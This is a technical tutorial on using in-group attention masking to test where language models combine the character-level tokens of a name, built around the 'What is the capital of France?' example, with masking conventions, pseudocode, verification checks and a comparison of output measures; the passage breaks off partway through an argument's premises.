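# Attention masking as a test of where language models combine the tokens of a name

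## How a model combines the pieces of a name

In attention masking, an experimenter blocks the exchange of information between chosen parts of the input inside a language model and observes how the output changes. One use of the method is to find where a model combines the pieces of a name that is split into several. No single piece identifies the thing named, so the model must combine them before it can answer a question about it. Blocking the exchange of information where this happens should interfere with it.

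The central example comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave a model the question "What is the capital of France?" split into single characters, so the model received "France" as six separate letters. When they stopped those letters from exchanging information, "Paris" lost most of its probability, largely to other capitals. The meaning of such a result depends on how a model handles its input and on what counts as "combining" a name.

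### Tokens and tokenization

A token is a word, part of a word or a single character that the model receives as one unit. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. The canonical token for a stretch of text is the one that the model's own tokenizer normally produces.

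Tokenizers split words according to the statistics of text, often ignoring meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) used a standard collection of sentences with labelled names and found that 87% of the names in their test set took two or more tokens. The median was three. For the models they studied, "France" is a single token, while "Mandelbrot" is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t".

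Character-level tokenization feeds the text to the model one character at a time. This doesn't require changing the model, because its vocabulary contains single characters as well as words. Canonical tokenization turns a text $x$ into tokens $(t_1, \dots, t_N)$, and character-level tokenization turns it into characters $(c_1, \dots, c_M)$. Each canonical token $t_i$ corresponds to a run of consecutive characters. The France question typically has seven canonical tokens, including the question mark, and thirty characters, including the spaces. Counting from 1, the letters of "France" occupy character positions 24 to 29. These six positions are the entity span, the consecutive positions that hold the pieces of one name.

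Experimenters artificially split a word that is normally one token, such as "France", so that they can run the same question with the word whole and compare the results. This comparison is impossible for a name that the tokenizer always splits, so Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied only words that the tokenizer can also encode as one token.

Models handle such splits better than their training on canonical tokens would suggest. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) asked a model for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It answered correctly in 95% of cases with the names intact and in 88% with the names cut in two. Splitting everything into characters is more disruptive, and the effect varies widely between models. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by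 3.5 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B-It and 35.8 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model whose score drops only slightly must have some way of recovering words from their letters.

### What happens at each position

The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A position's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. When "France" is entered as six single-letter tokens, it has six hidden states at every layer, one for each letter.

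A layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some authors call the feedforward layer. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, as the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, makes plain:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

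Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the MLP. The equation omits some normalization steps. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. The original vector for the letter "e" therefore stays in the sum at position 29, and everything the model computes about the name at that position is added to it.

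The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\left(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1}\right)\right)$$

The matrices $W_I$ and $W_F$ hold learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The only index on the right-hand side is $i$, so the MLP at "e" can transform information that has already reached "e", but it cannot bring in information from the "F" five positions back.

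Attention does the fetching. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, explain it through three roles. Each position produces a query, a key and a value by multiplying its hidden state with three learned matrices. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value at $j$ is what it takes. For a single attention head,

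$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A layer runs many heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs into the update $a_i$.

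The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model learns by predicting the next token, and without the mask it could copy that token from the input. The in-group mask works the same way, adding more entries of minus infinity inside the name.

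After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position of the input into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To answer "Paris", the model has to give that token a high probability.

### Why the last letter matters

The causal mask gives the letters of "France" very unequal access to the name.

| Position | Letters of the name within reach | Other words that begin this way |
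|---|---|---|
| 24 | F | Finland, Fiji |
| 25 | F, r | French, Friday |
| 26 | F, r, a | fraction, Frankfurt |
| 27 | F, r, a, n | Frank, Franklin |
| 28 | F, r, a, n, c | Francis, Francisco |
| 29 | F, r, a, n, c, e | Frances |

Position 29 is the only one in the span that can attend to all the others. The preceding words "the capital of" may make a country more likely early on, but no earlier position can attend to the whole spelling. Even at the last letter, the name is slightly uncertain, because the question mark that rules out "Frances" comes one position later.

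The "e" can collect information from the other letters over several steps. Five of the fifteen permitted links between different letters lead directly into the "e". The other ten can combine earlier letters first. For instance, the "c" can already contain some information about "Fran" when the "e" draws on it one layer later. Busigin and Pinter found such relays in words that they had split into three or more tokens.

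Because of this asymmetry, researchers usually look for the whole name at its last token. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) does so too, citing several earlier works for the view that information about an entity gathers there. Morand and colleagues, however, concluded that the last token does not in general store the whole mention. They trained a short prompt vector to make a model write out a name from the hidden state at the name's last token. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly this way, and 93% when it could also attend to the original sentence.

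But their test is stricter than the France question requires. A model that wrote "New York City" for "NYC" would fail it, despite having identified the right city. To answer "Paris", a model needs to have identified the country, but it doesn't need to be able to spell the country's name.

### Concept aggregation and its neighbours

Concept aggregation means combining the pieces of a name into a representation that identifies the thing named. In the example, it has succeeded when some hidden state, most plausibly the one at the "e", is about as useful to the later layers as the hidden state of an unsplit "France" would be.

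Much of the literature calls this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model received it as "Libert" and "arian". Yang and colleagues use "word recovery" for something slightly narrower, which is that the canonical token can be read off the hidden states. Detokenization might therefore happen without word recovery, if a hidden state identifies France well enough for the layers above it but doesn't resemble the model's vector for the token "France". Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their measure, which depends on such a resemblance, would score that case as a partial failure.

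Researchers broadly agree that attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the MLP combines it with what the position already holds. How the MLP does this is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues describe a retrieval, in which the MLP layers look up the full word in a kind of internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the output of one early MLP up and down and saw the match with the intact word change smoothly, with no threshold, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. The masking test does not have to settle this, because on either account information from the earlier pieces must first reach the last one through attention.

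Three other processes take part in answering the question, and it is easy to mistake them for concept aggregation.

Subject enrichment adds facts about the thing named to its representation. Geva and colleagues describe how the hidden state at the last token of a subject comes to encode many related terms, such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor" for "Iron Man". For France, one would expect terms such as "Paris" and "French". Geva and colleagues attribute enrichment mainly to the early MLPs. The model must identify the subject, at least roughly, before it can enrich it, but the two steps may share layers, since an MLP that finishes composing the name may also start adding facts.

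A model stores facts in its weights, the learned numbers in its matrices. Training put the association between France and Paris there, and the prompt does not change it. An attention mask does not change the weights either, so if a masked model fails to answer "Paris", the fact is still stored. One can check this by removing the mask and asking again.

The answer must also reach the final position. In the upper layers, the final position attends to the enriched subject and extracts the one attribute needed to answer the question, a step Geva and colleagues call attribute extraction. This step also uses attention, but its links run from the final position back to the span, whereas aggregation inside the span uses links from one letter of "France" to another.

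### The hypothesis and its predictions

In-group attention is attention from one position in a span to positions in the same span. Yang and colleagues define it for the characters of one canonical token, but the term can also apply to the tokens of a longer name. In-group masking blocks only this attention, and only in chosen layers.

The hypothesis tested is that a model given characters first rebuilds words or parts of words and then works with those, rather than treating single characters as units of meaning. The alternative is that it reasons from the characters directly. For instance, the final position can attend to all six letters of "France", so in principle it could gather them without the model first combining them at the "e".

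To recall "Paris" in the France question, the model needs a representation of the country. Only attention can combine the six letters, because the MLP processes each position separately. If the model combines them inside the span, it does so through in-group attention, so blocking that attention should weaken the model's representation of the country.

The word "capital" is also split into seven letters, but the mask leaves the links among them open, so the model can still combine them and treat the question as a request for a capital city. The hypothesis therefore predicts that probability will move from "Paris" to the capitals of other countries. "Paris" could keep some probability, because it is a likely guess for a capital even without a country, and later positions can still attend to each letter of the country's name separately.

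Other outcomes would count against this reading. If "Paris" kept nearly all of its probability, then either the model did not need to combine the letters inside the span, or enough information bypassed the mask, for example through the question mark, which can attend to the whole name. If the model produced fragments unrelated to cities, the mask probably caused general damage, and the fall in the probability of "Paris" would be little evidence of how the model combines names.

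Once the "e" holds a usable representation of France, the links among the letters are no longer needed. Blocking them only in later layers should therefore reduce the model's performance slightly, while blocking them from the first layers onward should reduce it a lot.

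## Choosing which attention to block

To test these predictions, an experimenter marks the positions that hold the name, lists the attention links that begin or end there, chooses the layers and heads, applies the mask, and verifies that it blocked only the intended links. A mistake at any step can produce a misleading result. For example, if the mask misses the last letter, "Paris" may well keep its probability, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model never needed to combine the letters.

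### Marking the name

In the France question, the name occupies positions 24 to 29, counting from 1. Most software counts from 0, which lowers each position by one, but many models expect a special start token before the text, which raises each position by one. The two shifts cancel, so in a typical program the letters are still at 24 to 29. An experimenter who applies only the first shift will mask the space and "Franc", while applying only the second masks "rance?". Chat models usually wrap the question in a template of more tokens, which moves the name again. Searching the input for the six letters and printing the tokens at the chosen positions is safer than counting by hand.

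Yang and colleagues use two conventions for the end of a span. Their definition of a group of characters includes the character at the end index, but when they describe the mask they write the same group as $[s_i, e_i)$, which excludes it. Someone who took the index from the definition and the range from the mask would block "Franc" and leave the "e" free. That mask would leave open all five links into the "e", which matter most for the test.

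Leading spaces cause a similar ambiguity. The canonical token for a word in the middle of a sentence usually includes the space before it. Yang and colleagues define a group as all the characters of the canonical token, so in the France question the span would have seven positions, starting with the space, but they list only the six letters. The choice probably matters little, because the space comes before the letters and its position cannot carry information about them.

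The experimenter has to build the input sequence by looking up the token for each character. Pasting the ordinary question into a tokenizer would give canonical tokens. Yang and colleagues print the question with a gap between characters and an underscore for each space, and pasting that line in would also give the wrong input. Some characters have no token of their own. A tokenizer may use two tokens for an unusual letter such as "ð", so a name can occupy more positions than it has letters.

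When a name has more than one word, the experimenter has to choose how much of it the mask should span. "Emily Dickinson" is two tokens for Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. Split into characters, it has fifteen positions including the space, and 105 links between different positions. A mask that works one canonical token at a time blocks the 10 links inside "Emily" and the 45 inside " Dickinson", but leaves open the 50 that can carry information from the first name to the surname. This mask is right for testing whether the model can rebuild each word, but to test whether it can identify the poet, the span should cover the whole name.

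The text may also name the same thing twice. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to recognise relations such as "mother" from the outputs of attention heads, then scored how much each token contributed to a classifier's decision. One of their sentences introduces Jörmungandr, "alternately referred to as the Midgard Serpent or World Serpent", as a child of the giantess Angrboða. The dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the high scores fell on "Jörmungandr", and not mainly on its last token. In another sentence, about "Bourne's father Bob Bourne", the dataset marks only the name, but the high scores fell on the description of him as a father.

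These scores explain the classifier's decisions, and Popovič and Färber caution that they do not describe the model's own computation. They are still a good reason to look for aliases before masking. If an experimenter masked "World Serpent" and the model still named the right mother, it might have used "Jörmungandr" instead. The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by masking every mention, each as its own span, or by choosing a question with only one mention, such as the France question.

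### Four families of links

Each link connects an attending position to a position that supplies information. In a table of attention scores, the row usually represents the attending position and the column the supplying one, so entry $(29, 24)$ is the link through which the "e" at position 29 can receive information from the "F" at position 24.

Papers describe the direction of a link in conflicting ways. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the arrow from the attending position to the supplying one. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) draws it from the supplying position to the attending one, the direction in which information moves. Huynh and colleagues use "source" for the supplying position, while Geva and colleagues use it for the attending position. Geva and colleagues' definition also seems to contain an error,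 because it requires the attending position to come no later than the one it attends to, while their causal mask requires it to come no earlier.

Swapping rows and columns is therefore an easy mistake. The new mask then falls on links that the causal mask has already blocked, so nothing changes, and the experimenter may take this for a negative result. Unlike masks on other links, an in-group mask that covers a full square of rows and columns avoids this problem, because swapping the two leaves the square unchanged.

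The attention links that involve the name fall into four groups. The numbers below are for one attention head on the bare France question with a start token, which has 31 positions and 496 permitted links.

| Links | Number | What blocking them tests |
|---|---|---|
| Within the name | 15 between different letters, 6 from a letter to itself | Whether the model combines the letters inside the span |
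| From the name to earlier text | 144 | Whether earlier words help to settle what the letters spell |
| From later text to the name | 6 for each later position before the final one | Whether later text collects the name and passes it on |
| From the final position to the name | 6 | Whether the final position takes information directly from the name |

Only the links between different letters are directly relevant to concept aggregation, and they make up about 3% of the permitted links, which makes the test specific.

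Blocking the links to earlier text would show whether the letters rely on the hint from "the capital of". But the experimenter should leave the six links to the start token open. Models often put a large share of their attention there regardless of the content, and closing those links would greatly change the remaining weights.

In the bare question, the question mark is the only position after the name and also the final position, so the third family is empty. A chat template adds tokens after the question mark, which makes the two families distinct. The question mark could then gather the letters, and the final position could get them from the question mark without attending to the name.

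It is therefore important to state whether "later text" includes the final position. Huynh and colleagues set a good example in their study of how irrelevant pictures mislead a model that answers questions about pictures. For every mask, they list the supplying positions and the attending positions, and their "all text" covers everything after the last picture, including the final position. In the middle layers, cutting the irrelevant pictures off from the final position alone repaired 3% of the errors those pictures had caused, while cutting them off from all the later text repaired 47%.

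He and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from the prompt and blocked either the surrounding text or the final position from attending to it. For a question about France, blocking each separately would show whether the final position needs to attend to the name directly or can rely on information from other positions.

### The in-group mask

In the notation used earlier, $M_{jk}$ is the number added to the score between attending position $j$ and supplying position $k$. Let $S$ be the set of positions that hold the name, here 24 to 29. The mask that Yang and colleagues define amounts to

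$$M_{jk} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j, k \in S$$

in every chosen layer, with all other scores unchanged. For six letters this covers a square of 36 entries. The causal mask has already closed 15 of them, those in which a letter would attend to a later one. The new mask closes the 15 links from a letter to an earlier letter and also the 6 self-links, because the formula does not exclude $j = k$.

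The accompanying prose describes something narrower. Yang and colleagues define in-group attention as attention to "other positions in the same group", and they explain that the mask stops characters from attending to one another. On that description the self-links would stay open, and the formula would need one more condition:

$$M_{jk} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j, k \in S \text{ with } j \neq k$$

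Their code may follow either version. Blocking a position's attention to itself leaves the letter in the residual stream, but it changes what the attention heads compute there. A head that usually attends mostly to its own position has to put all its weight on other positions, and it can no longer add its own transformed copy of the letter. These changes could harm the model's performance even if it never combined any letters.

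The difference is clearest for the "F", which has no earlier letters in the span. The narrower mask leaves it untouched, while the formula as written changes its attention in every chosen layer. In the benchmark tests, Yang and colleagues masked every canonical token in the question, including any that had no pieces to combine. A question mark, for example, is often a canonical token of one character, and the formula as written still blocks its attention to itself. Some of the accuracy lost in those tests might therefore come from blocking tokens' attention to themselves, if the code followed the formula.

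The narrower mask is better for testing concept aggregation because it removes only the exchange between letters. Running the wider mask too would show how much the self-links contribute. If blocking only the six self-links moved much of the probability away from "Paris", the original result would be weaker evidence that the model combines the letters through attention.

### Blocking before or after the softmax

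Blocking a link before the softmax also raises the other weights in the row, because they must still add up to one. Suppose one head at the "e" gives 0.5 of its attention to the start token, 0.2 to the "e" itself, 0.2 to the five earlier letters together, and 0.1 to other text. Blocking the links to the earlier letters leaves a total of 0.8. The softmax divides each remaining weight by this total, so the start token's weight rises to $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$.

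| Supplying position | No mask | Earlier letters blocked before softmax | Earlier letters and self blocked before softmax | Earlier letters set to zero after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| The "e" itself | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Earlier letters | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other text | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The alternative is to let the softmax run as usual and then set the unwanted weights to zero. He and colleagues do this, calling it "attention lobotomy", to keep the other weights unchanged. If those weights rose, the experimenter could not tell whether the output changed because the model lost the blocked information or because it took in too much of everything else. The drawback is that the weights no longer add up to one, as they always did in training.

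The two methods are closer than the table suggests. If $B$ is the share of attention that the blocked links would have received, then for a single head with the same inputs

$$\text{head}_i^{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{1 - B}\,\text{head}_i^{\text{after}}$$

Both outputs mix the remaining values in the same proportions, so they point in the same direction. Blocking before the softmax only makes the output longer, by a factor of 1.25 in the example. But a layer combines many heads, and $B$ differs between them. The two methods give outputs of nearly the same length for a head that gives 5% of its attention to the earlier letters, but for a head that gives them 90%, blocking before the softmax makes the output ten times as long. The layer's total update can therefore differ in direction as well.

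Zeroing attention weights after the softmax keeps the other weights fixed only where the experimenter intervenes, because later layers compute their attention from hidden states that the intervention has changed. He et al. observed this in two of their five types of prompt, where blocking the surrounding text's attention to the name also sharply reduced the final position's attention to the name in late layers.

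Yang et al., Geva et al. and Huynh et al. all block attention before the softmax, so using that method makes results easier to compare with theirs. Running both methods takes little extra work, though. If the probability of "Paris" falls by about the same amount with both, the extra weight on the remaining positions is unlikely to be the cause.

### Choosing layers and heads

The simplest first run blocks the links in every layer and head. If the probability of "Paris" hardly changes, narrower masks are unlikely to have a larger effect. If it falls, the experimenter can try smaller sets of layers to find where the letters need to interact.

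Blocking attention in a single layer is rarely enough. The letters remain in the residual streams at their own positions, so information blocked from reaching the "e" in layer 3 can still reach it in layer 4. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked links in windows of neighbouring layers, with nine of the 48 layers per window in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J. Huynh and colleagues divided a 28-layer model into three bands. Yang and colleagues blocked from a chosen layer to the last when they measured accuracy, and only in the first five layers when they measured how many words they could decode from the hidden states. They do not give the layers for the France question, so anyone who repeats it has to try several ranges.

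Layer numbers need the same care as positions, because an error of one layer could mislead in a test of the first few layers, though it hardly matters when the mask covers the whole model. Huynh and colleagues count their layers from 0 to 27. Geva and colleagues number hidden states by the layer that produced them, so a block on the hidden states of layer $\ell$ acts on the attention in layer $\ell + 1$.

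Geva and colleagues block a link in all heads of a layer at once. This suits a first test because several heads may carry the same information, in which case blocking only one would reveal little. Blocking heads one at a time addresses the narrower question of which heads carry the information.

In many models, several heads share keys and values. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 32 heads with their own queries but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. A mask on the scores can still treat the 32 heads separately, whereas changing a key or a value affects all four heads that use it, and the effects also spread to other positions. Value Zeroing, a method that He and colleagues discuss, replaces a token's value with zeros. Zeroing the value of the "n" would cut the letter off from the "c" and the "e", but also from the question mark, which the in-group test needs to leave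 alone.

### Applying the mask

Several features of the software can stop a correct mask from working. If a row has no permitted links left, the softmax divides zero by zero, which gives an invalid number that can spread through the rest of the computation. In the France question this cannot happen at the name, because every letter can still attend to earlier text. It can happen at the first position if the model uses no start token and the experimenter masks every word with self-links closed, because the "W" of "What" then has nothing to attend to.

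Some programs avoid invalid numbers by using a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. In a fully blocked row, all scores then become practically equal, and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the whole input, including later positions that the causal mask should hide. The program still runs without an error. Leaving self-links open prevents both the invalid numbers and the misplaced attention, since every position can then attend at least to itself.

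Fast attention kernels, low-level routines that save time and memory by never storing the full table of scores, can also cause problems. Some accept only the ordinary causal mask, so a custom mask may cause an error, trigger a slower routine or have no effect, depending on the software. In the last case, the masked and unmasked runs give the same output, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't depend on the blocked links. Inspecting the attention weights does not always reveal the fault, because a program may switch to a slower routine that applies the mask whenever the user requests the weights. It is safest to use a plain routine that computes the scores explicitly for both runs, since different routines also round numbers differently.

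Some models use full attention in some layers and sliding-window attention, in which a position attends only to a limited number of recent positions, in others. A program may keep a separate mask for each kind of layer. Adding the new entries to only one of these masks would still allow attention between the letters in the layers that use the other mask.

Cached keys and values can also make the mask ineffective. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of positions it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. If the experimenter runs the question normally and then reuses that cache for the masked run, the mask has no effect, because the model combined the letters before the mask was in place and does not process them again. The masked run must therefore start with an empty cache.

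Once it does, the in-group mask is needed only while the model reads the prompt, because the tokens it generates lie outside the span and the stored keys and values already reflect the mask. Huynh and colleagues also apply their masks only while the model reads the prompt. A mask that blocks later text from attending to the name must grow to include each new token if the experiment continues beyond the first generated token. Otherwise, the new tokens can attend to the name.

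The following pseudocode applies the narrower in-group mask before the softmax. It assumes a start token, counts from 0 and builds the input from single characters.

```python
ids = [start_token] + [token_for(c) for c in question]
s, e = find_span(ids, "France")        # 24 and 30; e is one past the end
assert text(ids[s:e]) == "France"
```

block = table_of_false(len(ids), len(ids))   # row attends to column
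for j in range(s, e):
    for k in range(s, j):              # earlier letters only, not j itself
        block[j, k] = True
assert count_true(block) == 15

def edit_scores(scores, layer, block, layers):
    # scores already include the causal mask; this runs before the softmax
    if layer in layers:
        scores[all_heads, block] = -infinity
    assert every_row_has_a_finite_score(scores)
    return scores

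nothing = table_of_false(len(ids), len(ids))
clean  = run(ids, cache=empty)                        # no edits
dummy  = run(ids, cache=empty, edit=edit_scores,
             block=nothing, layers=chosen)
masked = run(ids, cache=empty, edit=edit_scores,
             block=block, layers=chosen)

first = min(chosen)
assert close(dummy.output, clean.output)
assert all_zero(masked.weights[chosen, all_heads, block])
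assert rows_sum_to_one(masked.weights)
assert close(masked.input_to[first], clean.input_to[first])
assert close(masked.hidden[all_layers, :s+1],
             clean.hidden[all_layers, :s+1])
assert not close(masked.hidden[first, s+1:e],
                 clean.hidden[first, s+1:e])
```

### Checking that the mask worked

The dummy run uses the same code with an empty mask. If its output differs from that of the clean run by more than small rounding differences, the intervention code changes the model even when it blocks nothing, and the experimenter has to fix this before interpreting any result.

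The blocked weights must be zero in every chosen layer and head. The first chosen layer allows a stricter test. Its input is the same in the masked and clean runs, so each remaining weight should equal its clean value divided by $1 - B$, as in the example where 0.5 became 0.625. In later layers the hidden states already differ, so the weights need not follow this rule.

Comparing hidden states reveals errors that the attention weights may not show. The hidden states should match the clean run up to the input of the first chosen layer, and an earlier difference means that the mask started too early. The first changes should appear at the "r". The start token, the earlier words and the "F" should match the clean run in every layer, because the mask blocks none of their attention and they cannot attend to the letters that change. If the "F" changes, the mask has blocked its attention to itself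 or covers the wrong positions. This comparison would also show which version of the mask a published program uses.

If no hidden state changes, then probably a kernel did not apply the mask, the program reused an old cache, or the rows and columns are swapped. The experimenter should make this comparison in the run that produces the reported prediction, not only in a separate test with different settings. The report should also give the exact positions and the text they hold, the layers and how they are numbered, the heads, the treatment of self-links, and whether the block comes before or after the softmax.

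## Reading the change in the predicted next token

Once a mask passes these checks, the masked and unmasked next-token distributions can be compared. For the France question, Yang and colleagues list the ten most likely next tokens with and without a mask on the six letters of "France".

Without the mask, "Paris" has a probability of 0.99977. Eight of the other nine tokens are variants or beginnings of the same answer, such as "paris", "París", "Par" and the Chinese name for the city. The ninth is a fragment of punctuation from program code. With the mask, the list looks like this:

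| Token | Probability | Capital of |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.181 | France |
| Rome | 0.169 | Italy |
| Berlin | 0.117 | Germany |
| Madrid | 0.066 | Spain |
| Toronto | 0.047 | No country, only the province of Ontario |
| Re | 0.039 | Unclear, could begin "Reykjavik" |
| Frankfurt | 0.038 | Nothing |
| London | 0.029 | United Kingdom |
| Nairobi | 0.024 | Kenya |
| Helsinki | 0.021 | Finland |

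These ten tokens have a total probability of 0.73. National capitals other than Paris account for 0.43, or 0.47 if "Re" is the start of "Reykjavik". The 0.27 outside the top ten is spread over at least 13 tokens, because none of them can be more likely than "Helsinki". Words such as "I" or "The", which a model might use to begin a refusal or a full sentence, can therefore have a probability of at most about 0.02 each.

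### Measuring the change

How large the effect looks depends on the measure. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of token $t$ without the mask and $q(t)$ its probability with the mask. Let $r$ be the right answer, "Paris", and $r'$ a chosen wrong one, "Rome". The measures below use natural logarithms, measured in nats. A fall of one nat in the logarithm of a quantity divides that quantity by about 2.72.

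$$\text{log-probability} = \ln p(r), \qquad \text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{p(r)}{1 - p(r)}, \qquad \text{logit difference} = \ln \frac{p(r)}{p(r')}$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t), \qquad \text{KL divergence} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Log-odds compare "Paris" with all other tokens together, while the logit difference compares it with one other token. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before the softmax, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the masked distribution is from the unmasked one.

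| Measure | Unmasked | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Paris | Paris | None |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.99977 | 0.181 | −0.818 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.0002 | −1.71 | −1.71 |
| Log-odds of "Paris" | 8.4 | −1.5 | −9.9 |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | At least 12.6 | 0.07 | At least −12.5 |
| Entropy | 0.003 | At least 2.7 | At least +2.7 |
| KL divergence from the unmasked run | 0 | 1.71 | +1.71 |

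Some entries are bounds because the lists stop at ten tokens. For example, "Rome" is missing from the unmasked list, so its probability there must be below about 0.0000035, the probability of the last token listed.

With the mask, "Paris" is still the most likely next token, but its probability is about 18%, now only 1.2 percentage points above that of "Rome". A test that checks only the top token would record no loss. A slightly stronger mask could make "Rome" the top token, and the same test would then record a complete failure.

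The probability of "Paris" is easy to understand, but the same change in a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it starts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose a mask on fewer layers had caused half the fall in log-odds, about 4.9 nats. "Paris" would still have a probability of 0.97, and the other half of the fall would take it to 0.18. If an experimenter masked more and more layers and each contributed equally to the fall in log-odds, a plot of the probability would stay nearly flat and then drop steeply, and the layers at the drop would wrongly appear to be the important ones.

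Log-probability has the same weakness when the model is nearly certain of the answer. In the half-damage example, it would have fallen by only 0.03 nats. It works well once the answer has become unlikely, because it still separates a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. But it doesn't show which other tokens became more likely.

Log-odds show the early damage that these two measures miss. In the France experiment, the odds of "Paris" went from about 4,400 to 1 in favour to about 4.5 to 1 against. But log-odds count every other token as wrong, including "paris" and "París". In the unmasked run, variants and beginnings of "Paris" make up about 92% of the probability outside the main token. Counting them as correct would raise the unmasked log-odds from 8.4 to 10.9. The fall would then be about 12.4 nats instead of 9.9, assuming the variants have little probability in the masked run.

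Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and, where they disagree, trusting the logit difference most. The logit difference is specific because a change that raises or lowers all cities equally cancels out. But they warn that it can also change when the model has simply broken. If the mask had made every token equally likely, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would have been zero, almost the same as the observed 0.07. Looking at the two answers separately helps distinguish these cases. The probability of "Rome" rose more than 48,000-fold, from below 0.0000035 to 0.169, so the model did not just drift towards uniform guessing.

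The rise in entropy shows that the model became uncertain. A value of 2.7 nats corresponds to about 15 equally likely tokens, and the true value may be higher because there could be many unlisted tokens. But entropy does not depend on what the tokens mean. It would hardly have changed if the mask had made the model 99.98% sure of "Rome". An even split between "Paris" and "paris" would have raised it by 0.69 nats, even though the model would have lost no knowledge.

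KL divergence adds almost nothing here to the fall in log-probability, although it is meant to compare the whole distributions. It weights each token by its unmasked probability, and "Paris" has nearly all of that, so the two measures are almost equal, at 1.71 nats. The divergence would have been about the same if the lost probability had gone to fragments of program code instead of capitals. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives weight to the tokens that gained probability, and the divergence is then at least 8 nats. A report of a KL divergence should therefore state its direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the direction that gives 1.71 nats here.

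The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda tested this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". They copied internal states from one run of GPT-2 small into another and looked for attention heads that affected the answer. Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names in the sentence to make the second run, they found one of these heads by measuring the probability of the right answer, and both by measuring the logit difference or KL divergence.

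Heimersheim and Nanda show a similar discrepancy between layers for a question about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, but its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. But *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, found nearly the same important heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal states.

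The most informative summary for the France question is the log-odds of "Paris" and the list of tokens that gained probability. The log-odds show how much the mask damaged the answer, and the list is the only evidence here of the kind of damage.

### From other capitals to a lost country

Yang and colleagues interpret the masked list as the output of a model that still understood the question and lost only the identity of the country. The argument has four premises:

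1. The unmasked model can answer the question from single characters.
2. The masked model still answers with cities, mostly capitals.
3. It could do so only if it had understood that the question asked for a capital.
4. A model that understood the question but did not know the country would produce this distribution.

The first premise is secure, given a probability of 0.99977.

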